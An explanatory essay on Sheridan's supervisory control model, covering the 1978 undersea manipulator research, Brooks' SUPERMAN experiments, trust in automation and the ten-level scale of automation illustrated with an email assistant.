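# Sheridan's Supervisory Control Model and Working with Machines One Does Not Understand

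## What supervisory control means and what an operator can leave unknown

In supervisory control, a person sets the goals for a machine and a computer does the moment-to-moment work of running it. Pilots work this way with an autopilot, as do the operators of power stations and undersea robots. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his co-author William Ferrell were writing about the idea by 1967, and a 1978 MIT report applied it to undersea manipulators. The name comes from the management of people, in which a manager gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed action and report back in summary. How closely the manager has to follow the work depends on how capable the staff are.

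A manager can ask for the accounts by Friday without knowing how the accountant reconciles a ledger, but does need some idea of when the figures are likely to be wrong. Whether a person can work with a machine in a similar way is less obvious, and depends on what the person hands over to it.

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, give the term a strict sense and a broad one. Their report came out of a two-day workshop of nine specialists that a committee of the US National Research Council convened in 1983. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through its own sensors and actuators. To close a loop is to measure the result of an action and let that measurement determine the next action.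 A car's cruise control does this: it compares the measured speed with the speed the driver chose and opens or closes the throttle accordingly. The broad sense drops the loop. It covers any computer that does substantial translating between the person and the process, whether it merges raw data into a readable display or expands a short command into many detailed actions, even without immediate feedback on how they went. (A lawn sprinkler on a timer, watering away in the rain, shows what acting without feedback looks like.)

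The supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, so a computer that corrects itself can look identical to one that only executes commands. Sheridan and Hennessy accept that the supervisor may not know which is running. This matters because if the computer does not correct for a slipping gripper, someone else must.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence, cites Sheridan's complaint that laypeople think of control as either wholly manual or wholly automatic. He remarked that systems that leave the operator nothing to do are rare in practice.

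### Two computers and five functions

Sheridan divided the computer's work between two machines. The human-interactive computer interprets the person's commands, displays the state of the system and may offer advice. The task-interactive computer runs the control loop. Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御とは* ("What is supervisory control?"), places the task-interactive computer close to the thing it controls. It sends signals back to the human-interactive computer, which interprets them and presents them in a form people can read. The link between the two may be slow or narrow, as Sheridan (1984) points out in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, and a single station may coordinate many task-interactive computers. None of this has to be sophisticated. In the simplest case Sheridan and Hennessy offer, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses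 "door open", and a few relays carry out the command.

The division matters because everything the supervisor learns about the task first passes through a sensor and two computers. Suppose a valve has stuck open, but the display shows it as shut because the computer sent the command to shut it. An operator will go and check the valve only if they know that the display shows commands rather than the valve's actual position.

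Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions. Driving with a basic cruise control, which holds a speed but does not respond to other traffic, involves all five. In planning, the driver decides before reaching the motorway where to use the device and at what speed. Instructing, which Sheridan also calls teaching, is pressing the "set" button at 110 kilometres an hour. Monitoring means watching the road and the speedometer and adjusting the speed slightly when conditions change. When a lorry pulls out, the driver intervenes by braking, which switches the cruise control off. Learning happens afterwards, when the driver remembers that the car lost speed on a long climb and ran too fast down the other side, and decides not to use the device in the hills.

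Three feedback loops of different durations connect these functions. The short loop stays within monitoring, as when the driver looks, adjusts the speed slightly and looks again. The intermediate loop runs from intervening back to instructing, as when the driver resets the speed after the lorry has gone. The long loop runs from learning to planning and may not close until the next trip. Sheridan and Hennessy place normal running in the short loop, minor faults and routine starts and stops in the intermediate one, and major faults, start-ups and shutdowns in the long one.

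Who performs a function varies from system to system. In the nuclear plants of the early 1980s, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards when conditions became extreme. Operators took the follow-up actions and handled less threatening failures themselves. Even when the machine does nearly everything, someone has to judge whether it needs help. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* describes the operator as working through "a talented assistant" and notes that a person must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether to step in.

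### Purpose, behaviour and mechanism

A driver can know the purpose, behaviour and mechanism of a cruise control. The purpose is to hold a steady speed on an open road. The behaviour is what it does under which conditions, including where it fails. It loses speed on steep climbs, disengages when the driver brakes, and will drive into a queue of traffic. The mechanism is how the parts produce that behaviour, such as where the speed signal comes from, what rule converts an error in speed into a throttle movement, and what moves the throttle. Most drivers know the purpose, learn the behaviour through use, and never learn the mechanism.

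Researchers on human-machine systems have made similar distinctions under various names. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) separate why a system exists, how it operates, what it is doing and what it looks like. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) sort the information on which people base their trust into purpose (why the automation was developed), performance (what it does) and process (how it operates). These three categories closely match purpose, behaviour and mechanism.

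Whether something counts as behaviour or mechanism depends on how much of the system one is considering. "The throttle opens when the car slows" is mechanism to someone thinking about the whole car, and behaviour to the engineer who designs throttle controllers. So someone who says operators must know how a machine works may mean that they need to know very little, perhaps the names of its main parts and what each one affects, or a great deal.

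Sheridan argues that a person who doesn't understand how the controlled process works can presumably control it only by trial and error, whereas someone who understands it can first run the trial mentally and predict what will happen. The process is the thing being controlled, such as a car and its engine, and Sheridan draws it separately from the computer that controls it. He limits the operator's internal picture to the process, the outside forces acting on it and the objectives, and does not include the computer's own workings.

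Sheridan's paper describes an experiment on diagnosing faults from a machine's behaviour alone, by Frank Laritz, who wrote a master's thesis on fault detection. Five people were given a closed box with two adjustable inputs and two outputs they could read. They could switch on a fault, vary the inputs and watch the outputs, but they never saw the contents, a simple network of resistors in which each fault disconnected one resistor. From their trials they wrote rules in everyday terms, of the form "when A is low and C is high, the failure is mode 2", and Laritz turned these into diagnostic programs. The programs diagnosed faults fairly well, sometimes including partial and double faults.

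Laritz then served as the subject himself, using a network so complex that Sheridan judged he had no advantage over someone new to it. His rules, learned from single, complete failures, identified all eight of those faults and the fault-free case. With two faults at once, the best of three ways of applying the rules named a fault that was present in 18 of 28 pairs. With partial faults, it identified 4 of 8. This second trial had one subject, and Laritz tested nobody who had the circuit diagram, so the result doesn't show whether knowing the mechanism would have improved diagnosis of double and partial faults, or whether practice on double faults would have worked just as well.

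Operators may also not know the purpose of a machine's features or procedures. Someone can know what a safety interlock does and how it is wired without knowing what it is meant to prevent. Sheridan and Hennessy mention a proposal to tell operators, at the equipment itself, why its designers had built it or written its procedures in a particular way. They thought this could be crucial in an emergency, when an operator has to judge whether to depart from a procedure or interfere with an interlock.

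### Machines that someone understands

A driver who cannot explain how cruise control works can ask its makers, who understand it. The driver's ignorance reflects a division of labour between users and makers. Plants in the 1980s relied on the same division, and their operators often had to consult the designers in emergencies where the reasons behind a design mattered.

Sheridan and Hennessy warn that even a designer's picture of a system may not completely match the system, because its parts can interact in ways that nobody anticipated, both in normal operation and during faults. Still, a designer surprised by such an interaction can usually trace it through drawings and code to a part that someone chose for a reason.

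Supervisors of neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), often cannot consult an expert who understands the mechanism. A network's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. The makers choose the procedure and can read every number, but for most outputs they cannot explain how the numbers combined to produce them, although researchers have explained fragments. A supervisor can still ask the makers what the system is for and how it performed in tests, but nobody can vouch, from knowledge of the mechanism, for how it will behave in untested conditions. That may be tolerable if supervisors need to know only a system's purpose and behaviour. If safe supervision has depended on an expert who knew the mechanism, the lack of one is a much bigger change than it appears to users, who could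 not see inside older machines either.

### Mental models, trust and transparency

A mental model is the working picture of a machine that a person uses to predict and explain what it does. Rouse and Morris define it as what lets people describe a system's purpose and form, explain its functioning and observed states, and predict its future states. They admit that this makes the term nearly a synonym for knowledge. Such models are everywhere and mostly go unexamined. The Open University's *Mental models* gives the example of what we expect when we turn up a heater's thermostat. Someone who expects a higher setting to warm the room faster has a mental model that is wrong for an ordinary on-off heater, though the room still gets warm.

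Rouse and Morris cite four studies that inferred people's models from their control actions or predictions, and in all four the inferred model differed systematically from the true one. Asking operators directly also has problems, because they often cannot describe what they know and what they do may contradict what they say. Sheridan and Hennessy suggest instead having operators state how likely each possible response of the system is to a given action, then comparing the forecasts with what happens. Many confident errors would indicate that an operator is overconfident and needs training or better information. This test measures knowledge of the system's behaviour, so an operator could pass it with no idea of the mechanism.

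Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, such as using the machine's output or leaving the machine in control. The distinction matters because trust does not always lead to reliance. Operators may trust an automatic system and still do the job by hand, because they have no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

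Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a machine beyond its capabilities (overtrust) rely on it when they should not, while people who trust it too little (distrust) turn down useful help. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust can also be more or less specific. A driver who relies on cruise control on flat roads and switches it off in the hills adjusts their trust to how well it performs in each condition, which is more useful than a single overall opinion of the device.

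Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex to understand completely in practice. On that view, trust partly substitutes for knowledge of the machine's mechanism, and knowledge of its behaviour keeps that trust accurate. But they also observe that people infer how a machine probably operates from what it does, and predict what it will probably do from how it operates. Laritz could have used the second kind of inference when his rules no longer covered the situation.

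Transparency is the loosest of these terms. Sheridan and Hennessy use it for a user's ability to "see through" to the workings of a system, but they also write of making its performance more transparent. The word now covers at least three things a machine can show a person. The first is its state, as when a dashboard light shows that the cruise control is on. The second is its intentions, as when a navigation system displays the next turn. The third is its workings, the rule or computation behind the action. A machine can show its state and intentions without showing its workings, so a demand for transparency is unclear unless it specifies which of the three is wanted.

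Sheridan and Hennessy start from the premise that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything in a complex, semi-autonomous system, and their ideal display shows only the information needed for a decision. They warn that the layers that hide detail, though efficient in normal operation, can make it very hard to tell what state the system is in when something goes wrong. This suggests that the five functions differ in which of the three kinds of knowledge they require. A driver who has a fair grasp of a cruise control's purpose and behaviour can plan a trip, monitor the system and intervene by braking without knowing anything about throttles. An operator may need to know more to handle a combination of faults that nobody has seen before, or to decide what to learn from it.

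## The undersea manipulator of 1978

### Moving and waiting

Supervisory control grew out of the signal delay that distance causes in remote control. In the 1960s engineers were planning mechanical arms for space that a person on Earth would operate while watching a television screen. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, put the round-trip signal time to the Moon through a relay satellite at five to six seconds. An operator would see the gripper close only after that delay, and might have knocked the object over in the meantime. Some researchers had thought that such a delay would make remote handling impossible.

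William Ferrell showed in a 1964 doctoral thesis and a 1965 paper that people could still do jobs that needed considerable accuracy when their feedback was delayed. His "minimal manipulator" could do little more than move in two directions and grasp. Operators used a strategy he called "move and wait", in which they moved a short way without feedback, stopped until the picture caught up, and then moved again. They did this so consistently that he could predict how long a job would take from the length of the delay, the time the job took without one, and the number of separate moves it needed. For example, a job that takes 20 seconds and eight moves without a delay would take 68 seconds with a six-second delay, because the operator would spend 48 seconds waiting.

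Black, one of Sheridan's students, repeated the test with a jointed arm that moved much as a human arm does. To create a delay, he recorded the television picture on one machine and ran the tape to a second, which played it back 3.5 seconds later. His three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. They too moved and waited, and the delay hindered them most in the parts of the job that needed the most precision.

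In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed letting the remote machine make some limited decisions. An arm that can sense whether it is holding a block does not need to wait for someone on Earth to check. The operator sends one instruction, "pick up the block", and the arm carries it out using feedback from its own sensors. The signal delay then occurs once per instruction instead of with every small movement.

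One of Sheridan's students had already tried this in simulation. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1966) drew a pair of fingers and a block on a computer screen and asked people to put the block into a hole. They could steer the fingers themselves or call up three short automatic routines: one grasped and lifted the block, another searched for the hole, and the last lowered the block and let go. With a delay of 12.8 seconds, one subject's average fell from 24 commands a run to 16 when he used all three routines, and the other's fell from 30 to about 20. Both found the job much easier, but neither clearly saved time. One took 286 seconds with the routines and 230 without, while the other took 207 and 210. With no delay, both subjects took roughly 50% longer when they used the routines, which irritated them.

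McCandlish also noticed that his subjects assumed they now only had to press switches, when they still had to judge distances and times. Each routine began by stopping all motion, but the simulated fingers were slow to respond, and the block sometimes drifted well out of position before it came to rest. A subject who knew about the drift could allow for it without knowing how McCandlish had written the routine.

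### Why the sea

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied supervisory control to undersea work. A teleoperator is a vehicle or arm with sensors and actuators that a person controls from a distance. Teleoperators were already in use at sea. In 1966 the United States lost a hydrogen bomb off Palomares, Spain. It settled on a slope at the edge of an undersea canyon with its parachute still attached. The crewed submersible *Alvin* found the bomb but became tangled while marking it. An unmanned vehicle called CURV then attached the lines and brought the bomb up. Brooks and Sheridan (1979) open *Superman* with this episode and count more than 50 remote vehicles at work within a decade.

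Unmanned vehicles could save both lives and money. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and below about 100 metres anyone working in the sea needed elaborate equipment to stay alive. For welding deeper than about 40 metres, an unmanned vehicle cost less per hour on the bottom than a diver or a crewed submersible. But divers worked about four times as fast as teleoperators, so the whole job could still cost more with an unmanned vehicle. A computer that speeded up the arm would lower that cost by shortening the job.

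Undersea vehicles could also face a delay, because a vehicle that doesn't drag a long cable has to communicate by sound. Brooks and Sheridan took the speed of sound in water as about 1,600 metres a second, so a message from a vehicle 1,600 metres down needs a second to reach the surface. The sound link also carries only about a tenth as much information as a coaxial cable. They estimated that a coarse picture of 128 by 128 points would take a further two seconds to arrive. An operator steering by such pictures would again have to move and then wait to see the result.

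Nobody knew how to build a robot that could handle the whole job, and a fixed routine would not work either, because many undersea tasks differ each time. But computers were getting smaller and cheaper. Sheridan proposed to automate what engineers understood and could predict, and to hope that the human supervisor would take care of the rest.

The US Office of Naval Research paid for the work. The Navy had a direct interest because its Naval Ocean Systems Center was developing a supervisory-controlled arm for a free-swimming submersible. Sheridan and Verplank's 188-page report covers research from March 1977 to June 1978. Much of it is a survey of the vehicles and the jobs they do, the sensors, arms and control stations, the programming languages then available for manipulators, and what researchers knew about how well people operate them. It also discusses theoretical models of supervisory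 control and lists the research still to do. The report introduced the scale of ten levels of automation, which later became its best-known part.

### Sharing and trading control

Sheridan and Verplank's account of who does what starts from four of the five supervisory functions: planning, ordering (which Sheridan later called instructing), monitoring and intervening. Sheridan added the fifth, learning, later. Planning included looking up information in the computer and trying out a possible action on a model.

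The computer's role depends on how it and the operator divide the work. When they share control, they work on the same task at the same time. The computer may relieve the operator, for instance by keeping the mechanical hand level so that it doesn't spill a liquid as the operator moves it. Or it may extend what the operator can do. If it cancels out the vehicle's drift, for example, it could let the operator work on a valve they could not otherwise hold on to.

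When the operator and the computer trade control, one hands the task to the other. A computer that fetches a tool by itself replaces the operator for that part of the job. The computer may also back up the operator, ready to take over if they fail. For example, if the link to the surface broke, it could stop the arm or bring the vehicle up.

Sheridan and his colleagues admitted that they had no quantitative theory to support this scheme. They offered it as an aid to thinking about what a computer should do for an operator, and it worked well enough when they designed such a computer. But designers cannot use it to predict how much time a trade will save, or when an operator will lose track of what the computer is doing.

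Sheridan and Verplank did draw one practical rule from it. When control passes between the operator and the computer, the interface should be "apparent", so that the operator notices the change. For example, the control arm might jerk slightly when the computer hands the task back. When the operator and computer share control, the interface should be "transparent", meaning that the operator stops noticing it and feels present at the task. This is nearly the reverse of the word's usual meaning, because a transparent interface in their sense shows the nut and the bolt very well but draws no attention to the computer in between.

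### Taking a nut off a bolt

Thurston Brooks built a working system on these ideas for his master's degree under Sheridan and called it SUPERMAN. The operator held a control arm, and a second arm of the same shape copied its movements at the task, an arrangement engineers call a master-slave manipulator. A computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, known in the laboratory as Murphy, could also drive the working arm. The operator taught the computer a job by moving the arm to the right places and pressing buttons such as GRASP and OPEN.

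Brooks and Sheridan's program for removing a nut, NUT-OFF, has 14 lines. The forces and distances are in the machine's own units.

| Line | Command | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RELATIVE | The computer will measure all positions from wherever the hand is when the program starts |
| 2 | LABEL 1 | Marks the start of a turn |
| 3 | DPATH | The hand goes to its recorded place on the nut |
| 4 | GRASP (200) | The jaws close with a force of 200 |
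| 5 | DPATH | The hand turns through 180 degrees |
| 6 | INCREMENT Y (−300) | The hand pulls back by 300, away from the bolt |
| 7 | IF FORCE Y > 100 | If the pull meets a force above 100, the computer runs line 8; otherwise it skips to line 9 |
| 8 | GOTO 2 | The nut is still on, so the program jumps to line 10 |
| 9 | GOTO 3 | The nut is free, so the program jumps to line 14 |
| 10 | LABEL 2 | Marks the steps for another try |
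| 11 | INCREMENT Y (300) | The hand moves forward again by 300 |
| 12 | OPEN | The jaws let go of the nut |
| 13 | GOTO 1 | The program returns to line 2 |
| 14 | LABEL 3 | The program ends with the nut in the hand |

The operator supplies everything in the middle column. For lines 3 and 5, the operator shows the computer a position by putting the manipulator's hand on the nut and pressing DPATH, then turning the hand and pressing DPATH again. The operator sets the forces and distances with a dial. The program then works on any similar nut, whichever way the bolt points. The operator guides the hand to the new nut and starts the program. A second short program drops the nut in a bucket, and the operator can store the two programs together under a single button.

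None of this requires the operator to know how the computer adapts the program to a new nut. Let $A_0$ stand for the position and orientation of the hand on the original nut, $A_k$ for its position and orientation at a later step of the lesson, and $B_0$ for where the hand is now, on the new nut. Each is a four-by-four array of numbers. The computer works out where to send the hand at that step as

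$$B_k = B_0\,A_0^{-1}A_k$$

The product $A_0^{-1}A_k$ describes the movement relative to the hand's starting position, for instance "half a turn about the wrist". Multiplying by $B_0$ makes the same movement start from the new position.

The computer then has to find joint angles that put the hand there. Brooks and Sheridan mention that solving this problem in a straightforward way for an arm with six joints leads to an equation of degree 524,288. If three of the joint axes meet at a point, the equation is of the fourth degree at most. Next the computer fits a smooth curve to the movement of each joint and times all the joints to match the slowest, so that they arrive together. The force in line 7 is an estimate as well. The hand has no touch sensor, so the computer infers the force on it from the effort at the joints.

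An operator can remove nuts all day without having heard of any of this, but it helps to know the rule in line 7. The program treats a weak pull as proof that the nut has come off, but the pull would also be weak if the jaws had slipped. The hand would then stop, empty, with the nut still on the bolt, and the program would end as if it had succeeded. An operator who knows the rule will look at the hand before going on to the next job. Someone who presses the stored button without having written the program may not know the rule.

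Brooks gave the operator several ways to follow and interrupt the program. A pointer on the screen moved down the list of commands as the computer carried them out, and the operator could run a new program one line at a time or at reduced speed. If a joint met too much force, the computer backed the arm away from the obstacle, beeped and displayed a warning. If a movement was beyond the arm's reach, the computer cancelled the program and gave the reason. The operator could stop the arm with a button or take over by pulling on the control arm, and a red panic button cut the power.

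When the operator took over from the computer, the two arms no longer matched, because the control arm had stayed still while the computer moved the working arm. If the working arm had jumped to match the control arm, it might have hit something, so the computer kept the difference at first and removed it gradually. Until it had finished, the working hand could move in a direction the operator did not expect. The operator usually did not notice this when the mismatch was small, but in an emergency with a large mismatch, it would help to know why the arm was behaving oddly and that pressing the stop button would speed up the correction.

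### Person against computer

In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control. In the crudest, the operator moved each joint with an on-off switch. In the next, the operator used a joystick to set the arm's speed. The other two used the control arm, one with force feedback, which let the operator feel the working arm touch things, and one without.

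The six tasks were fetching a tool from a rack, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting 13 objects into two buckets by size, opening or closing a valve, and filling a bucket with a shovel. Plastic beads stood in for the sea bed. The operators watched on television, with either one view or two. Seven people took part. Brooks, the experienced operator, had more than 200 hours of practice. Four others had about 20 hours of training on average, and two had only three hours. Four of the tasks had three operators each, and the valve and digging tasks had one each.

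The full design called for 1,120 runs, which Brooks and Sheridan cut to 680, partly by calculating some times instead of measuring them. For the nut and the valve, people did only the manual runs. Brooks and Sheridan calculated the time for supervisory control by adding the time an operator needed to bring the hand to the nut and the fixed time the computer needed to unscrew it. The comparison also left out the time needed to write a program. That is reasonable for a vehicle that removes hundreds of nuts, but much less so for one that goes down to do a single unfamiliar job.

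On these terms, supervisory control was faster than the switches, the joystick and the control arm without force feedback. Only the force-reflecting arm was slightly faster, and people using it made more errors. Some of the differences in errors were small, and for fetching a tool, Brooks and Sheridan doubted that the difference between the force-reflecting arm and the computer was statistically significant. The computer could in principle have copied the operator's best movements and been at least as fast, but it lost time on calculations and moved more rigidly than a person who could feel what the hand was doing.

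Untrained people gained most from the computer, which makes sense because the automatic part of a task takes the same time whoever starts it. They had little idea what went on inside Murphy, but three hours' practice was enough for them to benefit. With so few subjects, though, individual talent could make a large difference. One newcomer was faster than Brooks after five minutes and made fewer errors.

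Supervisory control introduced a new kind of error. In the sorting task, people sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the computer carried the object to the wrong bucket. Knowing how the computer planned the path would not have prevented this.

After the experiments, Brooks and Sheridan noticed that people had complained of tiredness and boredom during the manual runs and needed rests, but had done the supervisory runs back to back without anyone planning it. The experiments weren't designed to measure fatigue, so this at most suggests that supervisory control is less tiring. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a separate preliminary evaluation, also reports shorter task times when the person and computer traded control, and a preference for this over manual control.

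The biggest gap is that Brooks didn't test delay, which was the reason for supervisory control. He had meant to test both a time delay and a slow picture, but the equipment wasn't ready. He and Sheridan argued that they had therefore tested manual control under the conditions most favorable to it, and that supervisory control would show a bigger advantage in the deep sea. They were probably right that the advantage would be bigger. Still, McCandlish's two subjects had worked with a long delay, and the automatic routines had saved them commands and strain without clearly saving time. His routines were cruder than SUPERMAN's, so his result doesn't settle the question either.

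### Why not knowing did no harm

The experiments show that people could do six practical jobs without knowing much about how the computer worked, and the design of SUPERMAN suggests why. They cannot show that such knowledge was useless, because Brooks and Sheridan did not compare operators who understood the computer with operators who didn't. Brooks knew the system intimately, but he also had ten times as much practice as the trained subjects, so his results cannot isolate the effect of that knowledge.

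The operator didn't understand the matrix arithmetic, but it determined only how the arm would reach the nut. A short list of commands that the operator could read specified which nut to reach for, how hard to grip it and how to test for success. If the arithmetic had been wrong, the arm would have gone to the wrong place. The operator could have seen this on the screen and pressed the stop button without knowing the cause.

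Someone also understood everything in the machine. If NUT-OFF kept failing on a certain kind of bolt, Brooks could trace the failure to a line of the program or to the way the computer estimated force, and change it.

The operator did need to know how the machine behaved, sometimes in detail. SUPERMAN's ADAPT command, for example, allowed for a tool rack that had shifted slightly. Each time the arm fetched a tool, the computer recorded where the arm had found it and permanently changed the stored program to match. Brooks and Sheridan advised using the command with discretion. An operator who didn't know about it could have been baffled when a program behaved differently from the day before.

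The operator also relied heavily on being able to watch the manipulator. In the laboratory the picture was clear and immediate, a collision might blow a fuse, and a dropped nut landed on the floor. With the manipulator 1,600 metres down and connected by a sound link, the operator would not learn that the jaws had slipped until seconds later, perhaps from one coarse picture, and by then the program might have gone on to the next step. Supervisory control was meant for those conditions, where an operator would have had to rely more on knowing beforehand when the program was likely to fail.

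## The ten-level scale of automation

Sheridan and Verplank proposed their ten levels to counter the idea that a system is either automated or not, as Sheridan recalls in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. Their original table was three pages long. One column listed what the person did and another what the computer did, and arrows showed which steps depended on others. Most people know the scale from a shorter list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000).

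The table below paraphrases the shorter list and applies it to an email assistant with access to the user's calendar. In the example, a client has written to ask whether Thursday's meeting can move.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens to the client's email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything | The user checks the calendar, writes a reply and sends it |
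| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The assistant lists every free slot in the next two weeks, and the option of refusing |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three slots |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests Friday at ten |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It drafts a reply and sends it once the user clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the reply after 60 seconds unless the user cancels |
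| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards | It sends the reply and notifies the user |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It sends the reply, and the user finds out only by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It sends the reply, and notifies the user only if it rates the change as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | It deals with the client however it decides to, and the user has no say |

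The 1978 wording differs from the later list in places. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) paraphrases the 1978 level 1 as the person doing everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. This makes sense for a teleoperator, because nobody can turn a nut on the sea bed without some kind of machine. At level 6, the 1978 computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it", while in the later list the human has only "a restricted time to veto".

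Level 6 covers a veto period of ten minutes as well as one of 15 seconds, but the difference can matter a great deal. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes the two modes of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In the semi-automatic mode, which roughly matches level 5, an operator has to approve each launch. In the automatic mode, which roughly matches level 6, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto one. The radar sometimes showed false targets when other Patriot batteries were close by, and 15 seconds was too short to rule these out or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar was targeting him. Crews usually left the system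 in automatic mode, and Cummings and colleagues report a belief that problems in that mode led to the incidents.

### Who decides and who is told

The scale combines control of the action with notification of the user. Up to level 6, each step changes who chooses the action or who can stop it. Levels 7 to 9 produce the same reply to the client and differ only in whether the user is told about it.

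A designer could combine the two in other ways. For example, an assistant could give the user a minute to cancel a reply, as at level 6, then report what it sent only if asked, as at level 8. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) construct this combination in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, and mention that a footnote to the 1978 table allowed for other variations.

A notification arrives too late to stop the email, but the user can still send a correction. The user also needs these notifications to learn how the assistant behaves. At level 8, a user who never asks could go months without discovering that the assistant books meetings over lunch. At level 9, users discover only the mistakes the assistant decides to report. None of the ten levels has the computer tell the person why it chose an action, so even a user at level 7 learns what the assistant does but not how it works.

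### Four stages instead of one

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. They kept the ten levels, but the title of their table, which the American research organisation MITRE reproduces, limits them to "decision and action selection".

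An email assistant might collect messages from three accounts and remove the spam without asking, which highly automates the acquisition of information. It might also automate much of the analysis by summarising long threads and marking the urgent ones, but leave every decision about a reply to the user. This assistant would rank at the bottom of the ten-level scale because the user makes all the decisions, even though the user will never get to decide whether to answer a client's email that the assistant has removed as spam.

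Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers choose a level for each stage by first considering how the automation affects the people who use it, and then its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and may add the new task of coordinating with the machine.

Cummings and colleagues describe a case in which one step up the scale affected how well people understood their task. Military personnel had to match missiles to missions. One display gave them detailed information and did some basic filtering (level 2). The other used a search algorithm to narrow the choices and showed them graphically (level 3). In preliminary results, users found that the first display took too much work, while the second left out details they needed to understand the problem completely. The displays also differed in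 how much they relied on graphics, so the algorithm may not fully explain these results.

### What higher levels cost when automation fails

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested a similar division of tasks. They separated four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The person, the computer or both could perform each function. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. Endsley and Kaber measured performance, workload and situation awareness, meaning how well people noticed what was going on, understood it and anticipated what would happen next.

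People benefited most when the computer implemented the actions, but only while it worked. If it failed, people who had left implementation to it were worse at recovering. When the computer selected the option, people had less work and better situation awareness, though performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, which casts doubt on the assumption that a person and a computer working together will combine their strengths.

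These results suggest that how serious a failure is depends on which function the computer has taken over, which a single level for the whole system would not show. But thirty people is a small group for comparing so many arrangements.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by "degree of automation", which rises when the computer takes on a later stage or does more within a stage. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, although the effect on workload was weaker. But situation awareness and performance during automation failures got worse. This harm was most likely to appear when the automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

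One possible explanation is that people who choose for themselves must look at the situation first, whereas people who receive a recommendation can accept it without looking. This explanation does not fit well with Endsley and Kaber's finding that situation awareness was better when the computer selected the option. The meta-analysis draws on more evidence, but it merges stages and levels into one ranking, which could hide exceptions like this one.

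The meta-analysis would support letting the email assistant sort and summarise freely but being more careful about letting it choose replies. Operators who only watch may also lose their skills over the years, which short experiments cannot measure. Too little automation also causes problems, among which Cummings and colleagues list overload in routine tasks under time pressure, inconsistent work, and boredom.

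### The dispute over levels

The main complaint about the scale is that it presents autonomy as a single quantity that a designer can turn up or down. Johnson and colleagues argue that "autonomy" has two everyday senses, and that a machine can have one without the other. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, as when a robot vacuum cleaner cleans a room alone. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, which the Mars rover lacked because NASA engineers controlled it closely. A machine at level 6 may be able to do the entire task by itself, which makes it fully self-sufficient. But it has no self-directedness, because it starts only when a person asks and works under that person's direction. Calling it semi-autonomous because level 6 is near the middle of the scale describes neither its full self-sufficiency nor its lack of self-directedness.

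A machine's level also depends on what counts as the task. The title of the 1978 table limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied the levels to whole systems. Some vehicles in the Urban Challenge, an American competition for driverless cars, could follow an empty road but not deal with traffic, so they were fully autonomous at road-following but only partly autonomous at driving. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to software that helps people explore data. A related difficulty arose when modules of a single system operated at different levels. The review found only five of the ten levels in use, and at the highest of these the software acts and then informs the person.

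A higher number does not always mean that the computer has more power. At level 2 the computer only lists options, but if the person has no other way to find out what they are, it can effectively decide the matter by leaving some out.

Johnson and colleagues' deepest objection is that the levels describe how much the machine does but not what the person and the machine need from each other. They expanded level 6 into a table of these needs. A person who has to approve an action may need to know the reasoning behind it and how confident the computer is. The computer may need information about the person's preferences and any limits on what it may do. In the email example, the user might want to know why the assistant chose Friday, and the assistant might need to be told that the user leaves early on Fridays. They also noticed that level 6 gives the person time to stop the computer, yet the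 1978 table includes no function for stopping it.

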